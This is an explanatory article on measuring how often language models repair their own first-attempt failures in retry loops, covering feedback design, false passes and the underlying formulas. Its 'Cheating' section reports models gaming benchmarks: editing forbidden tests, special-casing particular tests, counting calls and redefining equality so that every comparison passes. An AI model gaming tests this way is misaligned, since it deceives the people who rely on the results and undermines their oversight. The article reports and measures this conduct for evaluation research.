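# Correction rate: measuring how often a model repairs its own initial failures

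## What the correction rate measures and where it came from

The correction rate measures how often an AI model that fails a problem on its first attempt solves it within a set number of further attempts. It differs from accuracy, which measures how often the model is right. Researchers mostly measure the correction rate on language models, which produce text or code, and mostly on tasks where something other than the model can check the result, such as programming exercises with tests.

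### The retry loop

Measuring the correction rate requires a loop of answering and grading. The model's answer before any feedback or revision is the *first attempt*, or attempt 0. A *grader* decides whether the answer is right. Depending on the task, the grader is a test suite, an answer key or a proof checker (a program that verifies a formal proof line by line). If the answer is wrong, the model may receive *feedback*, meaning whatever it learns between attempts. This can be nothing, only the fact that the answer was wrong, or a failing test and its expected output. The model then makes a *retry*, which is any further attempt at the same problem, and the grader checks again. The run normally ends when the grader accepts an answer or the model reaches the *attempt limit*, the maximum number of retries per run.

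Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, ran this loop on a simulated robot arm. A language model writes a program to make the arm lift or stack cubes, and the simulator executes it. When the program fails, a set of fixed rules sorts the failure into one of 14 types and looks up a short instruction for it, for example that the arm must grasp the object before lifting. The simulator resets the scene and the model writes a new program, up to five times. On 252 initial failures, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (a small open model for code) recovered 85.3% within the limit. It still recovered 68.3% of the same failures when it was given only the original request again, without feedback. Because the rate depends on the feedback, a reported rate means little without a description of the loop used to measure it.

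### Three numbers from one run

Suppose a model faces 100 problems. It solves 60 on the first attempt, and it solves 20 of the 40 failures on later attempts.

| Number | Calculation | Result | What a reader learns from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-attempt accuracy | 60 of 100 | 60% | How often the first answer is good enough to use |
| Final accuracy | 80 of 100 | 80% | How many problems end up solved if one pays for the whole loop |
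| Correction rate | 20 of 40 | 50% | How often the loop rescues a problem that needed rescuing |

The two accuracies divide by all the problems, and the correction rate divides by the failures alone. A model that solves 95 problems at once and one of the remaining five later has a final accuracy of 96%, well above the 80% in the table, and a correction rate of only 20%. (The names vary here too. *FormalRTL* (2026), which deals with generating chip designs, has "Initial Success Rate" and "Final Success Rate" for the two accuracies.)

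The correction rate can help in choosing a model for a setting where tests are available and retries are easy. *Let Execution Do the Teaching* (Mishra, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) evaluated several coding models on 26 C++ tasks, with four trials per task and one round of test feedback. A reference model called Luna and a fine-tuned model, SFT v5, had nearly the same first-round accuracy, at 24.0% and 23.1%. After the feedback, Luna had solved 64.4% and SFT v5 39.4%, because Luna repaired 42 of its 79 failures (53.2%) and SFT v5 repaired only 17 of 80 (21.2%). The two models worked from different prompts, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

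A model that does better in the first round can also have a lower correction rate. Synth v1, another model in the same evaluation, beat SFT v5 in the first round with 36.5% but repaired a smaller share of its failures, 15.2%. With so few failures, the difference in correction rate could easily be due to chance.

The correction rate can also help show whether a model uses feedback. In *Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints* (2025), a language model generated 72 formal models of railways, 23 of which were correct on the first attempt. It repaired 6 of the 49 failures by itself and 28 with feedback from a validator. The first attempts were the same in both cases, so the rise in the correction rate from 12% to 57% comes from the change in repair method.

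When there is no validator, the interesting figure is how often a model corrects its own wrong answers without help. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured this by asking a model the same question again after it had answered. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, Llama3-8B-Instruct corrected 44.9% of its wrong answers, while Deepseek-7B-Chat corrected 5.6%.

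### From self-refinement to separate rates

The loop became popular in 2023, well before the measure did. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write an answer, criticise it and rewrite it, for up to four rounds. Across seven tasks, from dialogue to code optimisation, scores rose by about 20 points on average. The exception was maths, where GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1% and GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%. The models rarely identified their own mistakes, and ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths answers was that everything looked good. When an outside source could identify wrong answers, the gain on maths grew to more than five points.

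*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin et al., 2023) added unit tests, which run a program on known inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. In each turn, the model writes code, explains it or traces its execution, and receives feedback on whether it is correct. The loop stops when the feedback indicates that the code is correct or when the turns run out. Accuracy rose by up to 12 points where tests were available and by 2 to 3 points on database queries, which had no tests.

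Both papers report accuracy before and after the loop but give no correction rate. The rise in accuracy equals the repairs minus any correct answers the revisions broke. For one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, translating programs from C++ to Python, a reader can still calculate the rate, because the loop revised only programs that had failed their tests and so could not break a correct one. In Self-Refine, the model also revised answers that were already right, so a reader can't calculate the rate from the two accuracies alone.

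Within the year, Huang and colleagues found that models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Olausson and colleagues found that repairing code often did no better than using the same amount of computation to generate new programs.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research on self-correction in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* to find out why the results disagreed. They divided self-correction into three stages (initial answer, feedback, refinement) and found that the main problem was feedback. Models can improve an answer when they get reliable feedback, but they seldom produce it when prompted to criticise their own answers. The survey found no major work in which such prompting had succeeded on general tasks under fair conditions. The exceptions were tasks whose answers can be split into parts that are easy to check, such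 as a list of politicians born in New York. Self-correction also worked with reliable external tools, especially code interpreters, and after fine-tuning on large amounts of data, often more than 100,000 examples.

Kamoi and colleagues attribute many of the earlier successes to the experimental set-up. Some experiments used the answer key during correction. The RCI method, for instance, used it to leave correct answers unchanged, so it could never make a correct answer wrong. Other experiments started from needlessly bad first attempts. In some Self-Refine tasks, the prompt for the first answer contained mismatched examples, while the prompt for the revision had proper ones.

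A weak first prompt especially distorts the correction rate. It adds failures on problems the model could have solved the first time, and these are easy to repair, so the rate rises even though the model is no better at repairing failures. The survey recommends starting from the "best-possible" first answers by giving the first attempt, as far as is practical, the same information and tools as the later stages. Its checklist also calls for researchers to state whether they are testing the claim that a model can correct itself alone, that it can do so with outside help, or that correction beats other methods that use a similar amount of computation.

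The name "correction rate" was in use by the same year. For *KOR-Bench*, Ma, Du and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,250 reasoning questions based on invented rules, so that remembered knowledge would help as little as possible. In one experiment they gave 16 models up to four retries. After each wrong answer, they told the model only that it was wrong and asked it to check and answer again. Accuracy rose by 10.36 points on average, with most of the gain in the first two retries.

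KOR-Bench, however, calculates a separate correction rate for each retry, dividing the problems solved on that retry by the problems still unsolved before it. If the model in the example above solves 12 of its 40 failures on the first retry and 8 on the second, its KOR-Bench rates are 30% (12 of 40) and about 29% (8 of 28). Its correction rate after two retries, as the term is used here, is 50% (20 of 40). The two definitions agree only at the first retry. The highest first-retry rate in KOR-Bench, 44.05%, is for multiple-choice questions about fictional worlds. Learning that an answer is wrong rules out an option, so some of that 44% is probably due to elimination.

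Researchers then began to report repairs and breakages separately. Yang and colleagues sorted answers into four cases by whether they were right before and after revision. Their "Critique Score" is the share of wrong answers that become right, and their "Confidence Level" is the share of right answers that stay right. Both are needed because a model can repair some of its wrong answers and still become less accurate overall. GPT-4 Turbo repaired 23.9% of its wrong answers on GSM8K, but its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. For every 1,000 problems, it fixed about 15 of 64 wrong answers and broke about 30 of 936 right ones.

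*S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defined a similar pair, the "Incorrect to Correct Rate" and the "Correct to Incorrect Rate", to measure how reinforcement learning affected a model that checks its own work. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) returned to the name "correction rate" and paired it with a "misjudgment rate" for right answers that become wrong after revision. On three difficult question sets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected 47.1% of its wrong answers and made 4.5% of its right ones wrong when using a method that searches the web for evidence. With a method that relies on the model's own checks, the figures were 40.8% and 7.5%.

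### One quantity under many names

By 2026 the measure still had no standard name. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) uses "repair rate", which reached 18.5% on 1,068 failed training questions when the retry came with a diagnosis of the error. *Reliable LLM-Generated Programs for High-Energy Physics Experiments through Graph-Grounded Software Knowledge* (2026) uses "repair success". Of 113 programs that failed at the start, 59.3% worked after five rounds of plain error messages, and 77.9% worked when a retrieval system supported the repair. *VRL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of computer-control tasks, counts recoveries after a first-trial failure. In one setting, a model with no memory of its earlier trials recovered from 76 of 157 failures.

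All the names below refer to the share of initial failures that end in success.

| Name | Where | What the model has to go on when it retries |
|---|---|---|
| Correction rate | Tie and colleagues | Its own checks, or evidence from a search |
| Critique Score | Yang and colleagues | The same question again |
| Incorrect to Correct Rate | Ma and colleagues, *S²R* | Its own verification |
| Conditional recovery@k | Aphale and Singh | Nothing new, or an instruction chosen by failure type |
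| Conditional recovery | Mishra and colleagues | Test results |
| Repair rate | *Detection Is Not Enough* | A retry request, with or without a diagnosis |
| Repair success | *Reliable LLM-Generated Programs for High-Energy Physics Experiments through Graph-Grounded Software Knowledge* | Error messages, with or without retrieved material |
| Recovery after first-trial failure | *VRL-Bench* | Nothing, or a memory of earlier trials |

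The measures differ slightly in what counts as success. The *S²R* rate depends only on the last answer, so a problem that the model solves on its second try but gets wrong on its third counts as uncorrected. Recovery@k counts a problem as a success if any retry within the limit is right. It also differs from pass@k, a common measure in code generation that estimates the chance that at least one of k independent samples is right. Pass@k covers all problems, including those the model would have solved on the first try.

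Other papers use similar terms for different measures. In *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), a study of agents that control robots, the recovery rate is the share of failed actions that led to a verified recovery before the episode ended, which was 57.7%. An agent can recover from several failed actions in an episode and still fail the task. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) reports a recovery rate of roughly 36% for one agent, but it measures recovery from departures from the path a human took through a website, and these departures need not be failures. The "Recovery Score" in *TraceCAD* (2026), on computer-aided design, does start from initial failures, but it gives less credit for slower repairs. A success on the first retry counts as 1, on the second as one half, and a problem that stays unsolved as 0, so late repairs pull the score below the correction rate.

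## Deciding what counts as a failure, as feedback and as a repair

Two people can run the same model on the same problems and report different correction rates, because the rate depends on which attempts they count as failures, what feedback they give the model between attempts, and what they require of an answer to count it as a repair. Any one of these choices can change the rate by tens of percentage points.

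### Failures of format

A model can solve a problem and still be marked wrong if the grading script fails to extract its answer. The grader needs a bare program or number, but the reply may also contain explanations, formatting marks and long stretches of reasoning. When this *answer extraction* fails, the problem counts as an initial failure, and the model can "repair" a correct solution by presenting it again more neatly.

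In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models up to four retries on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, and passed the error message back after each failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 73.2% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 86.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lighter model from the same family. Arimbur partly attributes this to Pro's reasoning text, which sometimes interfered with extracting its code. Pro then gained 17.1 points over its retries, more than any other model. Some of that gain is probably just cleaner formatting, but Arimbur doesn't report how much.

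The effect is easier to see with Qwen3 32B, which Arimbur ran with and without thinking mode. With thinking on, long reasoning traces ended up in the code and caused syntax errors.

| Qwen3 32B on HumanEval | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| First-attempt accuracy | 87.8% | 75.0% |
| Initial failures | 20 | 41 |
| Failures repaired | 8 | 23 |
| Correction rate | 40% | 56% |
| Final accuracy | 92.7% | 89.0% |

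Thinking mode raised the correction rate but lowered the number of problems eventually solved. Most of the extra failures came from the extraction step, and many were easy to fix. The 18 problems that thinking mode never solved are also poor evidence about repair, because Arimbur attributes them to API errors and persistent extraction trouble.

Format can also matter when extraction works. Arimbur tested four models on 50 problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming tasks in which a program has to read its input and print its output in a fixed format. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved none of them on the first attempt and eight (16%) after retries. Arimbur attributes the zero to the difficulty of the problems combined with the input and output format. The format probably played a large part, because Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model on HumanEval, solved 10% of the same problems on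 the first attempt. It is unclear how many of Flash's eight repairs changed the format and how many changed the algorithm.

A faulty benchmark can cause a first-attempt failure. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models solve a task within a set number of attempts when they get feedback after each failure. In 15 of their 100 coding tasks, the tests called a function that the prompt never named, so a model could pass only by guessing the name or reading it in the feedback. On one such task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw the right name in the failing test, renamed its function and passed without changing its logic. Qwen3 Coder Flash got the same feedback but kept the wrong name for all five attempts, even though it pointed out the mismatch in its fourth reply. The two models used the feedback differently, but a first-attempt failure on this task doesn't show whether a model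 can program. Yen and colleagues left the 15 tasks out of their model comparisons.

### Sorting failures into classes

The remedy is to record why each first attempt failed and to report the correction rate for each class of failure. *PROBE* (2026), a code generation benchmark, separates wrong output, failure to compile, a crash while running and running out of time, and it has a different feedback message for each. *Guiding LLMs at Inference Time via Bregman Tilting* (2026) adds messages for replies that contain no code and for replies that break off before the code is complete. A workable scheme for code would be:

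- No usable answer reached the grader, because the reply broke off or extraction failed.
- The program doesn't run, for example because of a syntax error or a missing name.
- The program starts but crashes or runs out of time.
- The program finishes and gives a wrong result.

A failed API call doesn't count as a failure, as feedback or as a repair, because the model hasn't answered yet. The experimenter should repeat the call and count only the answer that comes back.

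Models repair some classes of error much more often than others. Across Arimbur's seven models, the models repaired about 77% of name errors (the code refers to something undefined) and about 66% of syntax errors. They repaired about 45% of assertion errors, where the program runs but gives the wrong result, though they repaired about 63% of these on MBPP, a set of shorter and more basic Python problems. Models probably repair name errors more often because the error message contains the missing name, while an assertion error often shows only that the result was wrong, and the model has to work out why.

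An overall correction rate therefore depends on the mix of error types. Suppose a model repairs 77% of its name errors and 45% of its assertion errors. If it makes 10 name errors and 30 assertion errors, its correction rate is 53%. If it makes 30 name errors and 10 assertion errors, the rate is 69%, even though it is no better at repairing either type.

The error class should come from the first attempt and stay fixed, because fixing one error can uncover another. On one HumanEval problem, Llama 4 Scout produced a type error, then an assertion error, then a type error again before it passed.

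Whether to exclude format failures depends on what the rate is for. A misplaced character is a real failure if another program will read the model's output, but format failures are noise if the rate is meant to measure whether the model can find and fix mistakes in its own reasoning. Reporting the rate with and without them covers both uses.

### How much the feedback gives away

Feedback ranges roughly from none, to a bare verdict, to error messages, to failing tests with their expected outputs, to comments from a reviewer who knows the answer. More information doesn't always help. *FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared six kinds of feedback on 572 Python tasks, with five models and one repair attempt per task.

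| Feedback | What the model receives | Programs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Test results, static analysis, the fixed message and the expert review together | 63.6% |
| Expert review | Comments from a language model that has seen the correct solution | 62.9% |
| Test | Failing inputs, error traces and expected outputs | 57.9% |
| Minimal | A fixed message that the code is wrong | 53.1% |
| Compiler | Warnings from a tool that inspects the code without running it | 49.2% |
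| Skilled review | Comments from a language model that has not seen the correct solution | 48.8% |

The bare message that the code was wrong worked better than two kinds of feedback with far more content. One task suggests that the more detailed feedback may have pointed the model to the wrong place. The faulty program passed too many arguments to a function. The test's error trace pointed to the mismatch, and the model removed the extra argument. The static analyser warned about unused arguments, and the model left the real fault in place. The reviewer without the solution suggested several changes to other parts of the code, and the model added unnecessary error handling.

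These percentages aren't strictly correction rates, because Dai and colleagues supplied the faulty programs. Some were correct solutions with a planted bug, some were wrong answers from a language model, and some contained real bugs from public projects. Giving every model the same failures allows a cleaner comparison between kinds of feedback, but a model's own mistakes may be harder or easier for it to repair.

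The value of feedback also depends on the model. Yen and colleagues gave four models five attempts at each of 40 tasks from HumanEval Pro, where the model has to write one function and then a harder one that builds on it. The table gives the share of all tasks solved within the five attempts.

| Model | Fresh attempts, no feedback | Told only that the code failed | Shown up to two failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
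| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

Without feedback, the models are within 11 points of each other, and Gemini 3 Flash is last. When they can see failed tests, the gap between best and worst exceeds 50 points, and Gemini 3 Flash is second. A bare verdict helped Sonnet a good deal but hardly helped DeepSeek or Qwen. Yen and colleagues suggest that Sonnet can work out for itself why its code failed. In the coding tasks, 48% of Qwen's revised programs were identical to the ones that had just failed.

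### Near-ideal feedback

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models repair nearly all their errors when the feedback is good enough. It used five models from the Llama and Claude families and nine kinds of task, including competition maths, science questions and multiplication of large numbers. When a model got a problem wrong, it received feedback and tried again, for up to ten rounds, with all its earlier answers and feedback in view.

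Feedback had three levels. At the lowest, the model was told only that its answer was wrong. At the middle level, the same model was given the correct answer, along with the worked solution where there was one, and wrote comments on its own mistake. At the highest, a different model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the comments using the same material. A filter removed the final answer from the comments so that the model being tested couldn't copy it.

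Better feedback raised accuracy. On AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with comments from GPT-4.1 mini, 26.7 points more than with the verdict alone. But every model levelled off below its *target accuracy*, the accuracy it would reach if it made full use of its feedback. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. Even the best models ended 15 to 25% below the target on AIME and 3 to 8% below it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

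To find out what went wrong on the problems that stayed unsolved, Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, sort the failures of two versions of Claude 3.7. Human annotators who checked a sample agreed with it 96% of the time. Depending on the task, between 62.8% and 100% of the unsolved problems were cases where the feedback was clear and correct and the model failed to act on it. Most of the others had wrong or unclear feedback. (The 100% includes AIME, which has only 30 problems, so it covers a handful of cases there.)

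The models also tended to repeat answers. A model that ruled out each rejected option would need at most three retries to get a four-option multiple-choice question right, but the models often kept returning to the same one or two options. Jiang and colleagues then sampled 25 answers per round and discarded those the model had already tried, which raised accuracy but didn't close the gap. They found no link between a model's failure to improve and either its confidence or how familiar the topic was likely to be.

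Newer models have less trouble on some tasks. In Yen and colleagues' experiments, seven models from 2025 and 2026 solved between 40% and 67% of 30 instruction-following tasks on the first attempt. After up to four retries, with a verdict on each requirement, they had solved between 93% and 100%. On tasks that test knowledge of a specialist domain, seven models ended with between 27% and 50% solved, even with the kind of feedback that worked best for each of them. A low correction rate under rich feedback therefore probably means that the model, rather than a lack of information, is limiting repair.

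### Moving information out of the first prompt

Feedback can also raise the correction rate by supplying what the first prompt should have contained. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of OpenCodeInterpreter on MBPP. The tool writes code, runs it and revises it. In the original version, the first prompt contains all the tests the program has to pass, while in the other, the model gets information about the tests only from the feedback after a failure.

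The first retry raised the share of solved problems by a relative 4.6% when the first prompt included the tests and by 871.4% when it didn't, averaged over three models. An increase as large as the second is possible only if the first attempts solved very few problems. One likely reason is that MBPP's task descriptions rarely name the function that the tests call, so the first attempt is partly a guess. In later rounds, results improved at similar rates with and without the tests in the first prompt.

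Kiecker and colleagues report completion rates, so this example uses invented numbers to show the effect on the correction rate. Suppose that with the tests in the prompt, a model solves 90 of 100 problems on the first attempt and four more on retries. When it sees the tests only after the first attempt, it solves nine on the first attempt and 85 on retries. Final accuracy is 94% both times, but the correction rate rises from 40% (4 of 10) to 93% (85 of 91). The model and the total amount of information it gets are the same in both cases. Providing the tests one step later turns 81 first-attempt successes into corrections.

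Kamoi and colleagues warned about this same distortion when they asked for the best possible first answers. The first prompt should include everything the model needs to understand the task, such as function names, the input format and a few example tests. The feedback should contain only what the experimenter can learn by checking the answer. An experimenter may want to leave out details that a real user would leave out, but the result then also measures how well the model handles vague requests.

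### Partial progress

A retry can fix part of a wrong answer, but the correction rate counts a problem as repaired only when the grader accepts the whole answer. It therefore leaves out many partial repairs when an answer has to meet many requirements.

For the specialist-domain tasks, Yen and colleagues calculated the share of initially missed requirements that the model met in its best later attempt. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 were each given the grading criteria when criticising their own answers. Their scores were almost equal, at 77.1% for Opus and 76.1% for GPT-5.2. But Opus went on to meet every requirement in 15 of the 30 tasks it had failed, a correction rate of 50%, while GPT-5.2 did so in 8 of 29, or 28%. With so few tasks, some of that gap may be due to chance.

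A model can keep making progress without ever finishing because a revision may break something that was right. GPT-5.2 had to review a podcast under 18 requirements and missed four on its first attempt. On its fourth, the only failure was a missing warning about a generalisation. The fifth attempt fixed that but broke a different requirement, which forbade the model to rewrite seriously problematic content. The run counts as uncorrected, which is the right result for a user who needs all 18 requirements met.

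Luck also raises partial scores more than it raises the rate of full repairs. Fresh attempts without feedback met 36.5% of the previously missed requirements on these tasks, but solved at most about 14% of the tasks outright. Partial progress is still worth reporting because it distinguishes a model that is close to a solution from one that is stuck. It needs its own name and column, and shouldn't count as a fraction of a repair in the correction rate.

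### False passes

The opposite error is to count a failed repair as a success. Tests cover only some of a program's behaviour, so a wrong program can pass them. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied such *false passes* by letting models generate programs until one passed HumanEval's own tests, then running the passing programs on a much larger set of hidden tests. In one example, a program meant to return the positive numbers in a list turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

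False passes became more common as the number of attempts grew, even though each attempt was independent of the ones before. The explanation is that models solve the easy problems within a few attempts, and the problems left over are those where a right answer is rare. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a chance *p* of being correct and a chance *q* of being wrong but passing anyway. If the run stops at the first pass, the share of passes that are false is

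q / (p + q).

About 3% of passes are false for an easy problem with p = 60% and q = 2%, but half are false for a hard problem with p = 2% and the same q.

Weak tests can badly inflate the correction rate even when they have little effect on first-attempt accuracy. This is because the correction rate covers only problems that the model has already failed, which are mostly the hard ones.

Stroebl and colleagues found that among the programs that passed, those from weaker models were more often wrong. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found that wrong answers from stronger models pass a fixed set of checks more often. These findings are compatible because the first is a share of the programs that passed and the second is a share of the wrong answers. A strong model produces few wrong answers, so even if many of them pass the tests, they make up a small share of everything that passes. Both findings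 mean that a grader's error rate measured with one model may not hold for another, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* recommends measuring it again whenever the model changes.

Unlike the models in Stroebl and colleagues' study, a model in a retry loop with test feedback sees the tests, or at least the ones it failed, and can fit its program to them. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) ran such a loop on fixes for real software bugs, using automatically generated tests as feedback. Of 22 patches repaired this way, 14 failed the hidden tests. Counting only the other eight as corrections would cut the correction rate by nearly two thirds. Withholding the generated tests from the model reduced overfitting, but the overfitting rate stayed high and slightly fewer patches passed the hidden tests.

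### Cheating

Some false passes occur because the model writes code to pass the tests and ignores the task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures this by changing the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written description. In one version, a single expected output is wrong. In the other, two tests require different results for the same input. The model is instructed to follow the description and to stop if the tests are flawed. A program that follows the description cannot pass, so every pass counts as cheating.

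On tasks built from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in Python projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of those whose tests expected one wrong output and 54% of those with contradictory tests. The models used four methods. Some edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others wrote code that detected a particular test and returned the value it expected, counted calls so that it could return a different result when the same call was repeated, or redefined equality so that every comparison was true.

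Zhong and colleagues also compared a single submission with up to ten submissions and feedback on failed tests. Averaged over all the models, the extra submissions raised the pass rate on the normal tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on the impossible tasks with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%. If every new pass counted as a repair, the second rise would give a correction rate of about 7% (5 of 67) on tasks that have no correct solution. This rate should not be subtracted from the rate on normal tasks, where a model can also pass by solving the task and has less reason to cheat. But it shows that a loop that rewards passing will produce some passes that are not repairs, and these may include some of the three points gained on normal tasks.

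The set-up greatly affects how often models cheat. In the tasks built from LiveCodeBench, replacing a plain request to pass the tests with an explicit order to stop and report flawed tests reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. On the SWE-bench tasks, letting models end the run and ask for human help lowered cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but reduced it much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also led to fewer honest solutions. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored the honest solutions and prevented test editing, though models could still write code for specific tests.

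### Keeping the grader's tests separate

The best protection against counting programs that fit the tests but not the task is to split the tests before the experiment. The model may see one part, which supplies the feedback. The other part, the *held-out* tests, decides what counts as solved, and nothing from it reaches the model. *FeedbackEval* uses one test suite for both purposes, so its figure for test feedback may include some such programs. *Guiding LLMs at Inference Time via Bregman Tilting* draws its feedback from a problem's public tests and half of its private ones, which leaves the other half unseen by the model.

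The held-out tests also have to be good. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), a study of automated program repair, found that patches often fit the tests without fixing the bug, and that such patches could pass even tests written by the software's developers. Extra tests should cover inputs that the feedback tests leave out, such as empty lists, decimals or very large values. A proof checker avoids most of this trouble because it accepts only valid proofs, but someone still has to check that the model proved the statement the problem asked for.

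The held-out tests should grade the first attempt as well as the retries. In the earlier example of 100 problems, 60 first attempts pass, 40 fail, and 20 of the failures pass later, so the correction rate with only one set of tests is 50%. If held-out tests reject five of the 20 repairs and four of the 60 first attempts, there are 44 initial failures and 15 real repairs, and the correction rate is 34%. Reporting both figures shows how much of the apparent repair came from weak tests.

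The four first attempts in this example are hard to classify. They failed the held-out tests, but the model had no chance to repair them because they passed the feedback tests, which ended the run.

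## Computing the rate and relating it to first-attempt and final accuracy

Once the grader has accepted or rejected every attempt, the correction rate takes one division:

C_K = (initial failures solved within K retries) / F

F is the number of problems the model failed on its first attempt, and K is the number of retries per problem. In the earlier example of 100 problems, F is 40 and the rate is 20/40, or 50%.

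### From a log to a rate

The log needs one row per attempt, with the problem, the number of the attempt (0 for the first) and the grader's verdict. The calculation then has five steps:

1. Take the rows for attempt 0 and drop any problem for which no answer ever came back. The number left is N.
2. Count the answers the grader rejected. This is F, and the list of failed problems stays fixed from here on.
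3. For each problem on the list, look for an accepted answer among attempts 1 to K. A problem counts once, whichever retry solved it.
4. Divide the number of repaired problems by F.
5. Check that the problems solved at once, the repaired problems and the problems never solved add up to N.

*What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026), a study of agents that fix real Python bugs, gives the figures for the first two steps. The agents made 450 first attempts, one of which was lost to a provider error. Of the other 449, 268 passed and 181 failed, so N is 449 and F is 181. The attempts covered only 75 tasks, so F counts failed attempts, not failed tasks, and one hard task can contribute several.

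F also has to include failures that the model never retried. In *Persistent Memory and Iterative Improvement in an LLM Agent for Chinese-Character Drawing* (2026), the agent retries only some of the characters it gets wrong. One version repaired 12 of the 45 it retried (26.7%), but those 45 were only 10.8% of its failures, so it repaired about 2.9% of all its failures. Leaving out unretried failures can also exaggerate the difference between versions. A second version repaired 37.9% of the characters it retried, and a third repaired 25.2%. But the second retried 25.9% of its failures and the third retried 34.6%, so they repaired about 9.8% and 8.7% of all their failures.

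### How the rate links the two accuracies

Suppose every run stops at the first accepted answer, so that the model can't lose a problem it has already solved. The problems solved by the end are then the ones it solved at once plus the ones it repaired:

problems solved = (N − F) + C_K × F

Dividing by N turns the left side into final accuracy. On the right, F/N is the share of problems failed at first, which is 1 − A_0. This gives

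A_K = A_0 + (1 − A_0) × C_K

and, solved for the correction rate,

C_K = (A_K − A_0) / (1 − A_0).

A reader can therefore work out the correction rate from the two accuracies even if a paper never mentions it. The same equation can be written for the problems that stay unsolved:

1 − A_K = (1 − A_0) × (1 − C_K)

In this form, the correction rate is the relative reduction in the error rate. If a retry loop is reported to cut errors by 73%, its correction rate is 73%, as long as each run stops at the first accepted answer.

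Two models can reach the same final accuracy by very different routes:

| Out of 100 problems | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved on the first attempt | 90 | 60 |
| Initial failures | 10 | 40 |
| Repaired | 2 | 32 |
| Correction rate | 20% | 80% |
| Final accuracy | 92% | 92% |

Model A needs retries on 10 problems and model B on 40, so A is probably cheaper to run. If no grader is available and the first answer must be used, A is right 90% of the time and B only 60%. B is the better choice for someone who expects many first failures with either model, provided its 80% correction rate holds on their problems.

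A model with low first-attempt accuracy can have a high or a low correction rate. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gave models up to 32 fresh attempts at arithmetic problems. A small model, R1-1.5B, solved 8% of three-digit additions in base 7 on the first attempt and 98% within 32, so its correction rate after 31 retries was about 98%. On base-7 multiplications with seven or more digits, it solved none within 32 attempts, so its correction rate was zero.

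Computing the correction rate from the two accuracies gives too low a figure if the model also revises right answers and makes some of them wrong. Yang and colleagues have a more general formula that multiplies the first-attempt accuracy, A_0, by the share of right answers that survive revision. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) applies this formula over repeated rounds, assuming that this share and the correction rate stay constant.

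The two accuracies also have to come from the same run. When Arimbur compared three repair prompts on HumanEval, Llama 3.3 70B's first-attempt accuracy was 81.1%, 82.9% and 84.1%, although the first prompt was the same each time. With the simplest repair prompt, the model went from 81.1% to 87.8% in two retries, a correction rate of 35%. Combining 87.8% with the first-attempt accuracy of 84.1% from another run would give a correction rate of 23%.

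Rounding distorts the correction rate most when first-attempt accuracy is high. If a paper rounds to whole percentages and reports a rise from 98% to 99%, the true correction rate could be anywhere between 0% and 80%. Computing the rate from raw counts avoids this problem.

### Seven models on HumanEval

Arimbur publishes the repair counts for all seven models.

| Model | Solved at once | Initial failures | Repaired on retry 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 | Never solved |
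|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 144 | 20 | 4 / 3 / 1 / 0 | 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 143 | 21 | 7 / 2 / 2 / 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 142 | 22 | 15 / 0 / 1 / 0 | 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 136 | 28 | 11 / 2 / 3 / 1 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 124 | 40 | 15 / 4 / 3 / 1 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 44 | 16 / 6 / 5 / 1 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 110 | 54 | 10 / 4 / 1 / 1 | 38 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro repaired a total of 28 of its 44 initial failures, or 63.6%. The next table ranks the models by each of the three measures, with the rank in brackets.

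| Model | First-attempt accuracy | Correction rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8% (1) | 40.0% (6) | 92.7% (4) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2% (2) | 52.4% (5) | 93.9% (2) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6% (3) | 72.7% (1) | 96.3% (1) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9% (4) | 60.7% (3) | 93.3% (3) |
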